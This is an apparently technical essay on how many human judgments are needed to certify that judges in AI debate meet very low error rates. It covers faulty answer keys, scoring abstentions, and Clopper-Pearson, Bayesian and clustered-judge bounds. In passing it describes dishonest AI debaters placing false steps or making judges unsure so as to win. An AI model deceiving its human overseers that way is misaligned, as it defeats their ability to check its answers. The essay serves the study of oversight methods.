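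Questions written by experts can contain errors too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the several hundred very hard problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

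The original vetting missed all these errors, so expert authorship alone is poor evidence that an answer key is accurate enough to certify judges at a 0.1% error rate. The 42% figure is not an estimate of how often an answer key for debates would be wrong, because a faulty problem doesn't always have a wrong answer, and a good leaf question should be far easier than a FrontierMath problem.

*Planted errors* offer another way to know the answer. Experimenters take material they believe is correct, change one detail and ask whether the judge notices. They can produce thousands of such items with little effort. If the original material already contains a fault, though, they may mark a judge who spots it as wrong. They may also plant cruder faults than a trained debater would choose, so a low error rate on planted faults doesn't imply a low one in debates. A high error rate is more informative,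 because judges who miss 2% of crude faults are unlikely to miss only 0.1% of those an adversary has picked. To make the test harder, experimenters can start from a machine-verified proof and let a dishonest debater decide where to put the false step.

Many leaf questions can't be checked mechanically, so their answers have to come from experts who have more time than the judges. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gives an idea of how far such experts agree. Physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which automatic grading had rejected an AI model's answer, to decide whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault.

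Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, or 29%. In 53 of these disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other did not. At least one student was wrong in each disagreement, so at least 56 of the 392 labels (14%) were wrong. A third review settled each disagreement. These were difficult cases, and the reviewers saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have led them to agree more often than they would have independently.

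*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used true statements from specialist sources such as NASA and paired each with a false counterpart written by the researchers. No domain expert verified the statements. The human judges were 57.6% accurate after a debate, so a few wrong answers in the key would make little difference to that result, but they would decide the outcome of a test with a target error rate of 0.1%.

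### When the key is less accurate than the judges

Let *k* be the share of questions on which the answer key is wrong. Whenever a judge is wrong, either the judge disagrees with the key or the key is wrong too. So

judges' error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the key + *k*.

Even if the judges never disagree with the key, their error rate could be as high as *k*. To certify a target below *k*, experimenters have to assume something about how the judges' mistakes relate to the key's.

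A faulty key can also make good judges fail. A test with a target error rate of 0.01% needs at least about 30,000 questions, and at that size it allows no errors. If each question has two possible answers and the key is wrong on 0.5% of the questions, it contains about 150 wrong answers, and a perfect judge appears to have made an error on each. To give a perfect judge a 95% chance of showing no errors, the key could be wrong on only about one question in 600,000.

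Having experts recheck only the disagreements between the judges and the key clears judges who were right, but misses cases where the judge and the key give the same wrong answer. Suppose the judges are wrong on 60 of the 30,000 questions, a rate of 0.2%, and the key contains the same wrong answer on 40 of those 60. The experts see only the other 20 errors, so the measured rate is 0.07% and the upper bound is just under 0.1%. The judges are then certified at 0.1%, although their true error rate is 0.2%.

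Such shared mistakes are plausible because the people who write the key can misread a question the same way the judges do. The physics review had a similar gap because the students checked only rejected answers. They would have missed any wrong answer that the grader accepted because it matched a faulty reference solution.

Experimenters can look for shared mistakes by rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well. But to show that such mistakes affect fewer than 0.01% of questions, they would have to recheck about 30,000 agreements without finding a mistake, so the saving disappears. They would have to recheck even more if reviewers miss some mistakes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) considers how many records of AI behaviour people must review to show that fewer than 5% contain a violation. If reviewers miss half of the violations,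 they must review about 119 records without finding a violation, twice as many as if they missed none.

Another possible remedy is a statistical correction published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Researchers now use it when one AI system grades another's answers, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In a debate test, the *sensitivity* is the share of wrong judgments that experimenters mark as wrong when they use the key. The *specificity* is the share of correct judgments that they mark as correct. The formula is

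corrected error rate = (apparent error rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If each question has two possible answers and the key's mistakes are unrelated to the judges', both quantities equal 1 − *k*. The formula becomes

corrected error rate = (apparent error rate − *k*) / (1 − 2*k*).

With *k* = 0.5% and 180 apparent errors in 30,000 judgments (0.6%), the corrected rate is about 0.1%. However, the correction is unreliable when *k* is larger than the target error rate.

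The correction requires a very precise value of *k*. If the true value were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate would fall from 0.1% to zero. Measuring a *k* of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 76,000 questions with trustworthy answers. Experimenters with that many such questions could test the judges on them directly.

Even if *k* is known exactly, the number of wrong answers in a particular key of 30,000 varies by chance, usually between about 126 and 174. If perfect judges show 150 apparent errors, their corrected error rate is zero, but the upper bound is about 0.07%, compared with 0.01% if the key were perfect.

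The formula can also give a negative error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to correct the results of an automatic classifier with a specificity of 96.8%. For that classifier, the correction is valid only if the apparent rate is at least 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero when the apparent rate is lower. In the debate test with *k* = 0.5%, judges who are wrong 0.02% of the time, twice a target of 0.01%, would get a corrected rate of zero or below in about a third of experiments. A corrected rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the judges met the target.

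The correction also cannot recover mistakes that the judges and the answer key share, because the experiment doesn't count them as errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with an automatic checker, which reported no defects in a batch of AI agents' work although human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected number was also zero, because the formula had no reported defects to scale up.

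In practice, *k* therefore has to be far below the target before the test begins. Evidence that it is should come from the same leaf questions, because an answer key that is accurate on ordinary questions may be much less accurate on the ones trained debaters choose.

### Scoring unclear answers

Some judges give no answer, run out of time, click the wrong button or say that both sides are equally likely to be right. Suppose judges give no answer in 1% of 30,000 cases and are right in all the others. The error rate is zero if experimenters leave out these 300 cases and 1% if they count them as errors, so whether the judges meet a target of 0.1% depends only on the scoring rule. Forensic scientists have a similar dispute about how to score inconclusive answers.

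Experimenters should score each abstention by the effect it would have in a real debate. If an unanswered question would go to a new judge, experimenters can leave out the abstention and score the new judge's answer. If one side would win by default, an abstention is an error whenever that side is wrong. If there is no rule yet, the cautious choice is to count every abstention as an error.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with planted defects, shows how such choices can affect a comparison. A scorer labeled each claimed defect real, not real or unverifiable. It classified every claim from one version of the review system as real or not real, but only 92.6% of the claims from another. Counting unverifiable claims as errors would raise the second version's error rate by 7.4 percentage points and leave the first version's unchanged.

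The researchers also retracted one of their comparisons because they had measured the two systems differently. For one system, they had used the share of claims settled by its own verification step (122 of 178), and for the other, the share on which the scorer gave a verdict (87 of 94).

Leaving out uncertain judgments can make judges look much more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when the researchers kept only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were about 28% of the total. A debate system could use such a filter if someone else decided the other 72%, but those decisions would need to be tested separately. Debaters might also learn to make judges unsure whenever an abstention would help the debater.

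The test needs a fixed time limit for answers, the same as in real debates. Epoch AI has a clear policy for AI models on FrontierMath. It ends an attempt once it reaches a stated length and scores a missing answer as wrong. In a debate test, experimenters can exclude a technical failure, such as a server crash, if they decide without knowing whether the judge was right.

Slips of attention should count as errors. A judge who meant to choose the honest side but clicked the wrong button still gives the dishonest side the win. If real judges can review and change their answers before submitting them, judges in the test should be able to do the same.

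When judges state probabilities, experimenters need a rule for turning these into verdicts. They could count anything above 50% as "yes", anything below as "no", and exactly 50% as an error. Leaving out answers between 45% and 55% would amount to letting judges abstain. If 1% of judgments fall in that range and half of them are wrong, leaving them out removes errors equal to 0.5% of all judgments.

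### What to fix before collecting data

Other people need to be able to check that experimenters made these choices before seeing the results. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, the researchers acknowledge that nobody can verify this for the scoring rule in one part of their experiment. Experimenters can avoid the problem by giving a dated copy of the protocol to an outside party before the first judgment. It should state:

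- the debate guarantee, its parameters and the target error rate that follows from them
- the source of the starting questions, the debater version, its prompts and the debate rules, and which changes will require a new test
- how judges qualify, what training and pay they receive, how long they work and what tools they have
- who writes the answer key, whether they can see the judges' answers, and what evidence shows that the key's error rate is far below the target
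- which judgments experts will recheck, including how many agreements
- how to score abstentions, late answers, slips, technical failures and stated probabilities near 50%
- the permitted reasons for removing a judge or a question, none of which may depend on whether an answer was right
- the number of judgments, when collection will stop and how to compute the upper bound

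## Computing the bound and the number of judgments needed

A short calculation gives the protocol's last item, the number of judgments and the rule for the upper bound. This section assumes that judgments are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in another. Experimenters can achieve this by drawing a new judge and a new question at random for every judgment. The questions can differ in difficulty, because a randomly drawn judge still gets a randomly drawn question wrong with probability *p*. If errors are clustered, as when a few judges each answer many questions, the experiment needs more judgments.

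### When nobody makes a mistake

If each judgment is wrong with probability *p*, then *n* independent judgments are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299, this is just under 5%. If judges make no errors in 299 judgments, then either their error rate is below 1% or the experimenters have seen a result that happens less than one time in 20.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a perfect result has a chance of exactly 5%:

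(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives *np* ≈ 2.996, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In a 1983 discussion, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero (cited in Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*). Later medical authors recommended reporting such a bound for complications that had not yet occurred.

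To plan a test, experimenters set *p* to the target error rate and solve for the number of judgments, *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. The table assumes 15 minutes per judgment and a working year of 1,800 hours.

| Target | Judgments needed, with no errors | Hours of judging | Years of full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 75 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 750 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7,500 | 4 |
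| 0.001% | 299,572 | 75,000 | 42 |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the same four sample sizes for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a sample size of 2,995 for software that reads financial documents.

The targets for prover-estimator debate cover this whole range. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 5, keeping the honest prover's payoff positive requires an error rate below 1.6%, which takes 191 judgments to show. With ρ = 4, the limit is 0.024%, which takes about 12,300. Keeping the added wrong answers to 5 percentage points with ρ = 4 takes about 490,000 judgments, or 68 years of full-time work. The safety case example, with a target of three in 100 million, would take nearly 100 million judgments and more than 13,000 years.

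A stricter confidence level requires far fewer additional judgments than a stricter target. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so a target of 0.1% takes 4,603 judgments instead of the 2,995 needed at 95%. Lowering the target to 0.01% while keeping 95% confidence takes ten times as many as the 2,995.

### When some judgments are wrong

If judges make *k* errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would have a chance of 5%. Let C(*n*, *i*) be the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* judgments are wrong. The bound *U* is the solution of

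sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *U*ⁱ × (1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* = 0 to *k* = 0.05.

This is the one-sided *Clopper-Pearson bound*, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1934. When *k* = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the equation for a perfect result. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound to decide whether to accept control software from an outside vendor, and gives it in a form that a computer can evaluate directly, with *U* as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. In Excel, this is BETA.INV(0.95, *k*+1, *n*−*k*).

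Statisticians call the bound exact because its guarantee holds for every sample size and every true error rate. The chance that the bound falls below the true error rate is often less than 5%, because the number of errors can only be a whole number.

For small error rates, the bound is close to a constant divided by *n*, and the constant depends only on the number of errors. It is 3.00 for no errors, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. One error in 3,000 judgments therefore gives a bound of 0.16%. To get a bound of 0.1%, experimenters need 4,742 judgments if judges make one error, 6,294 if they make two and 7,752 if they make three.

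The approximation is still fairly accurate for much looser targets. For a 5% target at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues list 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials for zero, one, two and three failures, and the approximation is within two trials of each figure.

### Why the usual margin of error fails

Introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval, based on the normal distribution. If *p̂* is the observed error rate, the 95% interval is

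*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

If the judges make no errors, *p̂* and the margin of error are both zero. The interval is then 0% to 0% whether they made 10 judgments or 10,000, so anyone who relied on it could certify that the error rate is below any target after the judges answered a few easy questions correctly.

The normal formula still fails when there are a few errors. After one error in 3,000 judgments, the one-sided version (with 1.645 in place of 1.96) gives an upper bound of 0.09%, so the judges would seem to meet a target of 0.1%. But judges whose true rate is slightly above 0.1% make at most one error in 3,000 judgments about 20% of the time, so the formula would pass them four times as often as a 5% risk allows.

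GS and colleagues reject the normal interval for this reason. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans safety tests of AI systems with a simplified version of the interval, whose margin is proportional to √(*p̂*/*n*) and is also zero when there are no failures. The normal interval is reasonable when there are many errors. With 100 errors in 10,000 judgments, it gives an upper bound of 1.16%, compared with 1.18% for Clopper-Pearson.

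### The chance that good judges fail

The zero-failure test rarely passes bad judges, but it also fails many good ones. If *n* is just large enough for the target and the judges' true error rate is a fraction *f* of the target, the chance that they make no errors is about 0.05^*f*.

Judges whose error rate is half the target therefore pass only 22% of the time, and those at a tenth of the target pass 74%. For a 90% chance of passing, *f* has to be about 1/28, which for a target of 0.1% means one error in about 28,000 judgments.

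A single error in 2,995 judgments gives an estimated error rate of 0.03%, so it is poor evidence that the judges' true error rate is above the 0.1% target.

Experimenters can give good judges a better chance of passing by planning a larger test that allows a few errors. Every test in this table has a target error rate of 0.1%, and judges with a higher error rate pass at most 5% of the time.

| Errors allowed | Judgments (rounded) | Pass rate at half the target | Pass rate at a quarter | Pass rate at a tenth |
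|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% | 87% | 99% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 17 | 25,500 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a judge's true error rate is a tenth of the target, allowing one error is well worth the extra judgments, because 58% more of them cut the risk of failing the test from 26% to 8%. A judge whose error rate is half the target needs a test that allows 17 errors and uses more than eight times as many judgments as the zero-failure test to have a 90% chance of passing.

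Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Available Guardrails* how to calculate the exact chance of passing before collecting any data. Experimenters first find the largest number of errors at which the Clopper-Pearson bound still meets the target. The chance of passing is then the binomial probability of making at most that many errors at the assumed true rate.

Their calculations show how fast the required sample size grows as the true error rate approaches the target. They consider AI systems that must meet a 10% error target in fifty categories at once, with an 80% chance of passing in each category. If the true error rate is 5%, each category needs 450 examples. At 9%, each needs 13,407. Similarly, for a target of 0.1%, judges with a true error rate of 0.09% would need about 600,000 judgments for an 80% chance of passing.

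Choosing a row of the table requires a guess at the judges' true error rate, and a small pilot study can't provide a good one. In 300 judgments, judges whose true error rate is half of a 0.1% target make no errors 86% of the time, and judges whose rate is a tenth of the target make none 97% of the time. An error-free pilot barely helps in choosing between a test of 4,700 judgments and one of 25,500. A pilot with several errors is more useful, because it shows that the full test would probably be a waste of money.

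Sample sizes between the rows also waste judgments. The exact minimum for allowing one error is 4,742 judgments, so a test of 4,700 still allows none. The extra judgments only give judges more opportunities to fail, and the chance that a judge with half the target error rate passes falls from 22% to below 10%.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, prefer tests that allow no failures, at least where testing is cheap and easy to repeat. They study software that estimates whether a shopper is old enough to buy restricted goods, and they require it to catch every under-age person in the test set. They argue that if a test allows some failures, nobody can tell whether the allowance reflects an acceptable risk or makes up for poor photographs in the test set, so they would rather improve the test set.

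Human judgments are expensive, though, and an answer key for thousands of leaf questions is unlikely to be perfect. If the key is wrong on one question in 10,000, a perfect judge will fail about 26% of the time on a 2,995-judgment test that allows no errors. In the test with 25,500 judgments and 17 allowed errors, the same key marks two or three correct judgments as errors on average, and a perfect judge almost always passes. These false errors make the bound higher than necessary but, unlike mistakes that the judges share with the key, don't invalidate it.

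The protocol has to fix both the number of judgments and the number of errors allowed in advance. Suppose experimenters plan for 2,995 judgments, see one error, and continue to 4,742, passing the judge if no more errors occur. A judge whose true error rate equals the target would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the experimenters instead started again after each failure, such a judge would pass at least one of five attempts 23% of the time. Experimenters can stop early only if they use methods that account for every time they check the data.

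Comparing two groups of judges takes even more data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 trials in each group, whereas 299 error-free trials are enough to certify that one group's failure rate is at most 1%. Showing that a training course halves judges' error rate can therefore take more trials than showing that trained judges meet a target.

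### Bayesian bounds

The 95% confidence level is a property of the test procedure, which passes judges who miss the target at most 5% of the time. A judge who has passed doesn't necessarily have a 95% probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on how plausible low error rates were before the test.

Bayesian methods make this starting point explicit as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible error rates. A beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* is a convenient choice. After *k* errors in *n* judgments, it becomes a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*, and the 95th percentile of this updated distribution is the Bayesian upper bound.

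Two priors are common when analysts don't want to assume much. The *uniform prior* (*a* = *b* = 1) treats all error rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The *Jeffreys prior* (*a* = *b* = 1/2) gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Its advantage is that analysts get equivalent answers whether they work with the error rate or another scale, such as the odds of an error.

The table shows the number of judgments each method requires for a target of 0.1%.

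| Errors | Clopper-Pearson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 2,994 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 4,741 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 6,293 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 7,751 | 7,000 |

The uniform prior reduces the number of judgments needed by exactly one. With the Jeffreys prior, the bound after an error-free test is about 1.92/*n*, so the test needs 36% fewer judgments. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, which gives a probability of about 2% that the error rate is below 0.1% before any data are collected, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior.

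Judges with error rates just above the target would pass the shorter test about 15% of the time. Certification in the sense used for debate guarantees allows only a 5% risk, so a bound from the Jeffreys prior can't provide it. The bound can still be a reasonable summary of the beliefs of someone who finds the prior reasonable.

The confidence bound limits how often the test would pass judges who miss the target. It suits a rule that a developer and a regulator agree on beforehand, since they needn't agree on a prior. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular group of judges may care more about the Bayesian bound, which shows how high those judges' error rate could plausibly be, given a prior and the data.

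Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian approach because it can give the probability of the event that matters, such as the next failure. With a uniform prior and *n* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 2,995 error-free judgments, the probability that the next one is wrong is 1/2,997, or about 0.03%. This is a third of the upper bound because it averages over all the error rates that remain plausible.

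Kaur uses a simpler Bayesian comparison between two possible failure rates, one unacceptable and one acceptable. If judges have an error rate of either 0.1% or 0.05%, a perfect result in 2,995 judgments has a 5% chance at the higher rate and a 22% chance at the lower one. A perfect result therefore multiplies the odds of the lower rate against the higher one by only 4.5.

Kaur derives the strength of evidence required from the harm each kind of mistake would do. If relying on bad judges would be 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying good ones, and both rates seemed equally likely at first, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 judgments without an error. A tester with good evidence about the judges from elsewhere could start from more favourable odds and need fewer judgments, but would have to defend those odds.

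### What testing alone cannot establish

Aviation engineers faced the same calculation decades ago, for much lower failure rates. The usual requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this requirement isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

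They also show that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A program therefore needs a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of surviving the next billion. Likewise, under a uniform prior, a judge who has made 30,000 judgments without an error has about a 50% chance of making no errors in the next 30,000.

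Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistical methods can't close this gap because there is too little evidence. In one of their examples, an engineer needs a system to have an even chance of surviving a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, the engineer would essentially have to believe that it did before the test began.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, the average time to the first failure is about 10 billion hours. That is about 1.14 million years with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

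They also find that a test that ends at the first failure can't reliably tell good systems from bad. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good systems, it accepts about half of those that fail at ten times the acceptable rate. Waiting for three failures lowers the share of bad systems accepted to about 2%, but the test takes three times as long.

Butler and Finelli note that testing is more practical when a system receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion level would take about 1.3 years. Human judges can't be tested faster than they work, because a realistic test gives them as much time per question as they would have in use. Hiring more judges shortens the calendar time but doesn't change the total hours of judging.

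Using a panel of judges can reduce the number of judgments needed if their errors are independent. Suppose three judges, each with an error rate of 1%, decide by majority. With independent errors, the panel is wrong 0.03% of the time, and showing that each judge meets the 1% target takes only a few hundred judgments. But if the judges tend to be wrong on the same questions, the panel's error rate could be as high as 1.5%. To certify the panel at 0.03% without assuming independence, experimenters would need about 10,000 error-free panel decisions, each requiring three judgments.

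Butler and Finelli make this argument about safety-critical systems that run several versions of a program and vote on the output. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even when the programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard and that other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

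Testing is still useful despite these limits. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring reliability is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, but thinks it is unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

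Researchers now apply the same mathematics to AI systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that society publicly set an acceptable failure rate for a system, as aviation did, and certify the system only if an upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed that rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that meeting aviation's figure of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion failure-free runs. At 15 minutes each, three billion human judgments would take 750 million hours.

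Ray and Thakkar use a solver to prove that a program behaves correctly on whole regions of its inputs, then sample only the rest. This needs up to a hundred times fewer runs on programs whose failures are rare and concentrated. The method works because a solver can prove properties of a program from its code, but experimenters have no comparable way to prove that a person will answer a whole class of questions correctly.

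Other recent work bounds different quantities. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance of encountering a failure that testers have not seen before, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) bounds the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a limited number of attempts. Neither quantity can replace the error rate in a debate guarantee. The first, for example, excludes mistakes that testers have already seen, but a judge who repeats one still gives the dishonest side the win.

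Kaur reviewed eight AI safety test sets, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to certify a failure rate of 1%, but none is large enough to certify 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. When no harmful answers occur, Kaur recommends also reporting the upper bound on the failure rate, which is 0.57% for AdvBench.

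Littlewood and Strigini describe two options for systems that need more reliability than anyone can demonstrate. Regulators can accept a system on other grounds, as aviation authorities did when they asked for good engineering practice instead of a measured software failure rate. Alternatively, engineers can design the surrounding system so that no single component has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time were based on the second option, and under them a safety case could never assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

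## Allowing for differences between judges and between kinds of question

The sample sizes given so far require a new judge and a new question for every judgment. To certify an error rate of 0.01% that way, experimenters would have to recruit about 30,000 people. More realistically, they might train 100 judges and ask each for 300 judgments. The total is still 30,000, but if one judge is careless, that carelessness affects all 300 of that person's judgments.

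### How repeated judgments shrink the sample

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how strongly errors cluster within a judge. It is the correlation between whether a judge errs on one question and whether the same judge errs on another. It is 0 if all judges have the same error rate, and 1 if every judge is either always right or always wrong.

When a judge gets one question wrong, the chance that the same judge gets another random question wrong is

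*p* + ICC × (1 − *p*).

With an average error rate of 0.01% and an ICC of 0.01, a judge who has made one mistake has about a 1% chance of making another, which is about 100 times the average judge's chance of error. When errors are this rare, even an ICC of 0.01 means that judges' error rates are very unequal.

The ICC determines the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. Kish introduced the idea for surveys, and Donner and colleagues later used it to plan medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, according to *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025). If each judge makes *m* judgments,

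design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

The factor *m* − 1 appears because each judgment shares its judge with *m* − 1 others. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

For 100 judges with 300 judgments each and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.01 = 3.99, so the effective sample size is about 7,500. If none of the judges makes a mistake, the upper bound is 3/7,500, or about 0.04%. Treating the judgments as independent would give 0.01%.

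| ICC | Effective sample size | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 23,100 | 0.013% |
| 0.01 | 7,500 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 970 | 0.31% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Asking the same judges more questions can't fully make up for this. With an ICC of 0.01, one judge never counts for more than 1/0.01 = 100 independent judgments, however many questions that person answers. A hundred judges therefore never count for more than 10,000, and their bound can't fall below 0.03%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take more than 300 judges.

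The 0.04% bound is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of the error rate, whereas a zero-failure test depends on the chance of seeing no errors. Suppose 3% of judges err on 1% of questions and the rest never err. The ICC is then about 0.01, and the exact bound is about 0.03%. No other pattern of differences between judges gives a higher bound at the same ICC, so the design effect is slightly too cautious here.

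With only a few judges, the estimate of how much judges differ is also unreliable. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated tests of text classifiers in which each author contributed several texts. The standard formulas gave accurate intervals only after she corrected for both the effective sample size and the number of authors. One common correction for the number of authors, applied to judges, reduces the effective sample size by about 20% with 10 judges and about 2% with 100.

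Experimenters have to compute the ICC from errors, not verdicts. Perfect judges all give the same verdict on a question, so their verdicts look strongly clustered even though they make no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a case of this with language models that judge the same item repeatedly. When the researchers pooled items with correct and incorrect answers, two of the models seemed to have much more strongly correlated judgments than the others. The difference disappeared when they analysed the two groups separately.

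Confidence scores can also mislead, because two judges' scores could look unrelated even though their rare mistakes coincide. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) constructs pairs of scores with a similar pattern. They are uncorrelated overall, but whether one score falls in the top 10% has a correlation of 4/9 with whether the other does.

### Why an error-free test cannot reveal its own ICC

The calculation above assumed an ICC of 0.01. Experimenters can estimate the ICC only by looking at whether errors come from the same judges, so they can't estimate it from a test with no errors.

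Two very different groups of judges can be about equally likely to make no errors in an experiment. In one group, every judge errs on 0.01% of questions. In the other, 97% of judges never err and 3% get half of all questions wrong, for an average error rate of 1.5%. If experimenters draw 100 judges from either group and collect 300 judgments from each judge, they have about a 5% chance of seeing no errors.

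Government statisticians have the same problem with surveys. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that when nobody in a sample has a condition, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. Their rule is to use the raw sample size and flag the result for a statistician to review. This works for a health report, but using the raw sample size in a debate test would mean assuming that judges don't differ, which gives the most favourable bound available.

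Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't help either, because every resample of error-free data is also error-free. Anglin proposes first adding a few invented successes and failures, but if there are no real errors, the resulting upper limit comes from the invented ones.

Under the cautious reading, we count the judges and ignore how many judgments each one made. If 100 randomly chosen judges each make 300 judgments without error, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of judges in the population are error-prone, meaning likely to make at least one error in 300 judgments. A judge with a 1% error rate has a 95% chance of making at least one error in that many judgments, while a judge with a 0.1% error rate has only a 26% chance.

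How much those 3% could affect the average error rate depends on how high a single judge's error rate can be. For each cap on individual error rates, the table gives the largest average error rate compatible with the clean result at 95% confidence.

| Cap on any one judge's error rate | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|
| 100% (no assumption) | 3% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.011% |

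Experimenters can make a cap on error rates more plausible by screening judges. A judge who errs on 10% of questions has only a 0.2% chance of answering 60 screening questions without a mistake. Screening only works if the screening questions are as hard as the leaf questions in real debates, and a cap of 1% would take several hundred screening questions per judge.

Veterinary scientists plan for this kind of clustering when a disease may be concentrated in a few herds. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that inspectors should test 9 animals in each of 62 herds to detect an infection that affects 5% of herds and 30% of the animals in those herds. Testing nine animals already gives a 96% chance of detecting the infection in an affected herd, so testing more per herd would add little. The planners had to assume both percentages because they can't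 be estimated from tests that find no infection.

The same reasoning gives a better layout for a debate test. To detect a population in which 1% of judges err on 10% of questions, experimenters need 29 judgments per judge, for a 95% chance of seeing an error from any given error-prone judge, and 313 judges, for a 95% chance of seeing an error from at least one such judge. The total is 9,077 judgments. If no judge can have an error rate above 10%, a result with no errors puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the average error rate. Under the same assumption, the 30,000 judgments by 100 people give a bound of 0.3%. Training and screening 313 people may cost more than the judgments it saves, but the extra people provide information about differences between judges that more judgments from the same 100 people can't.

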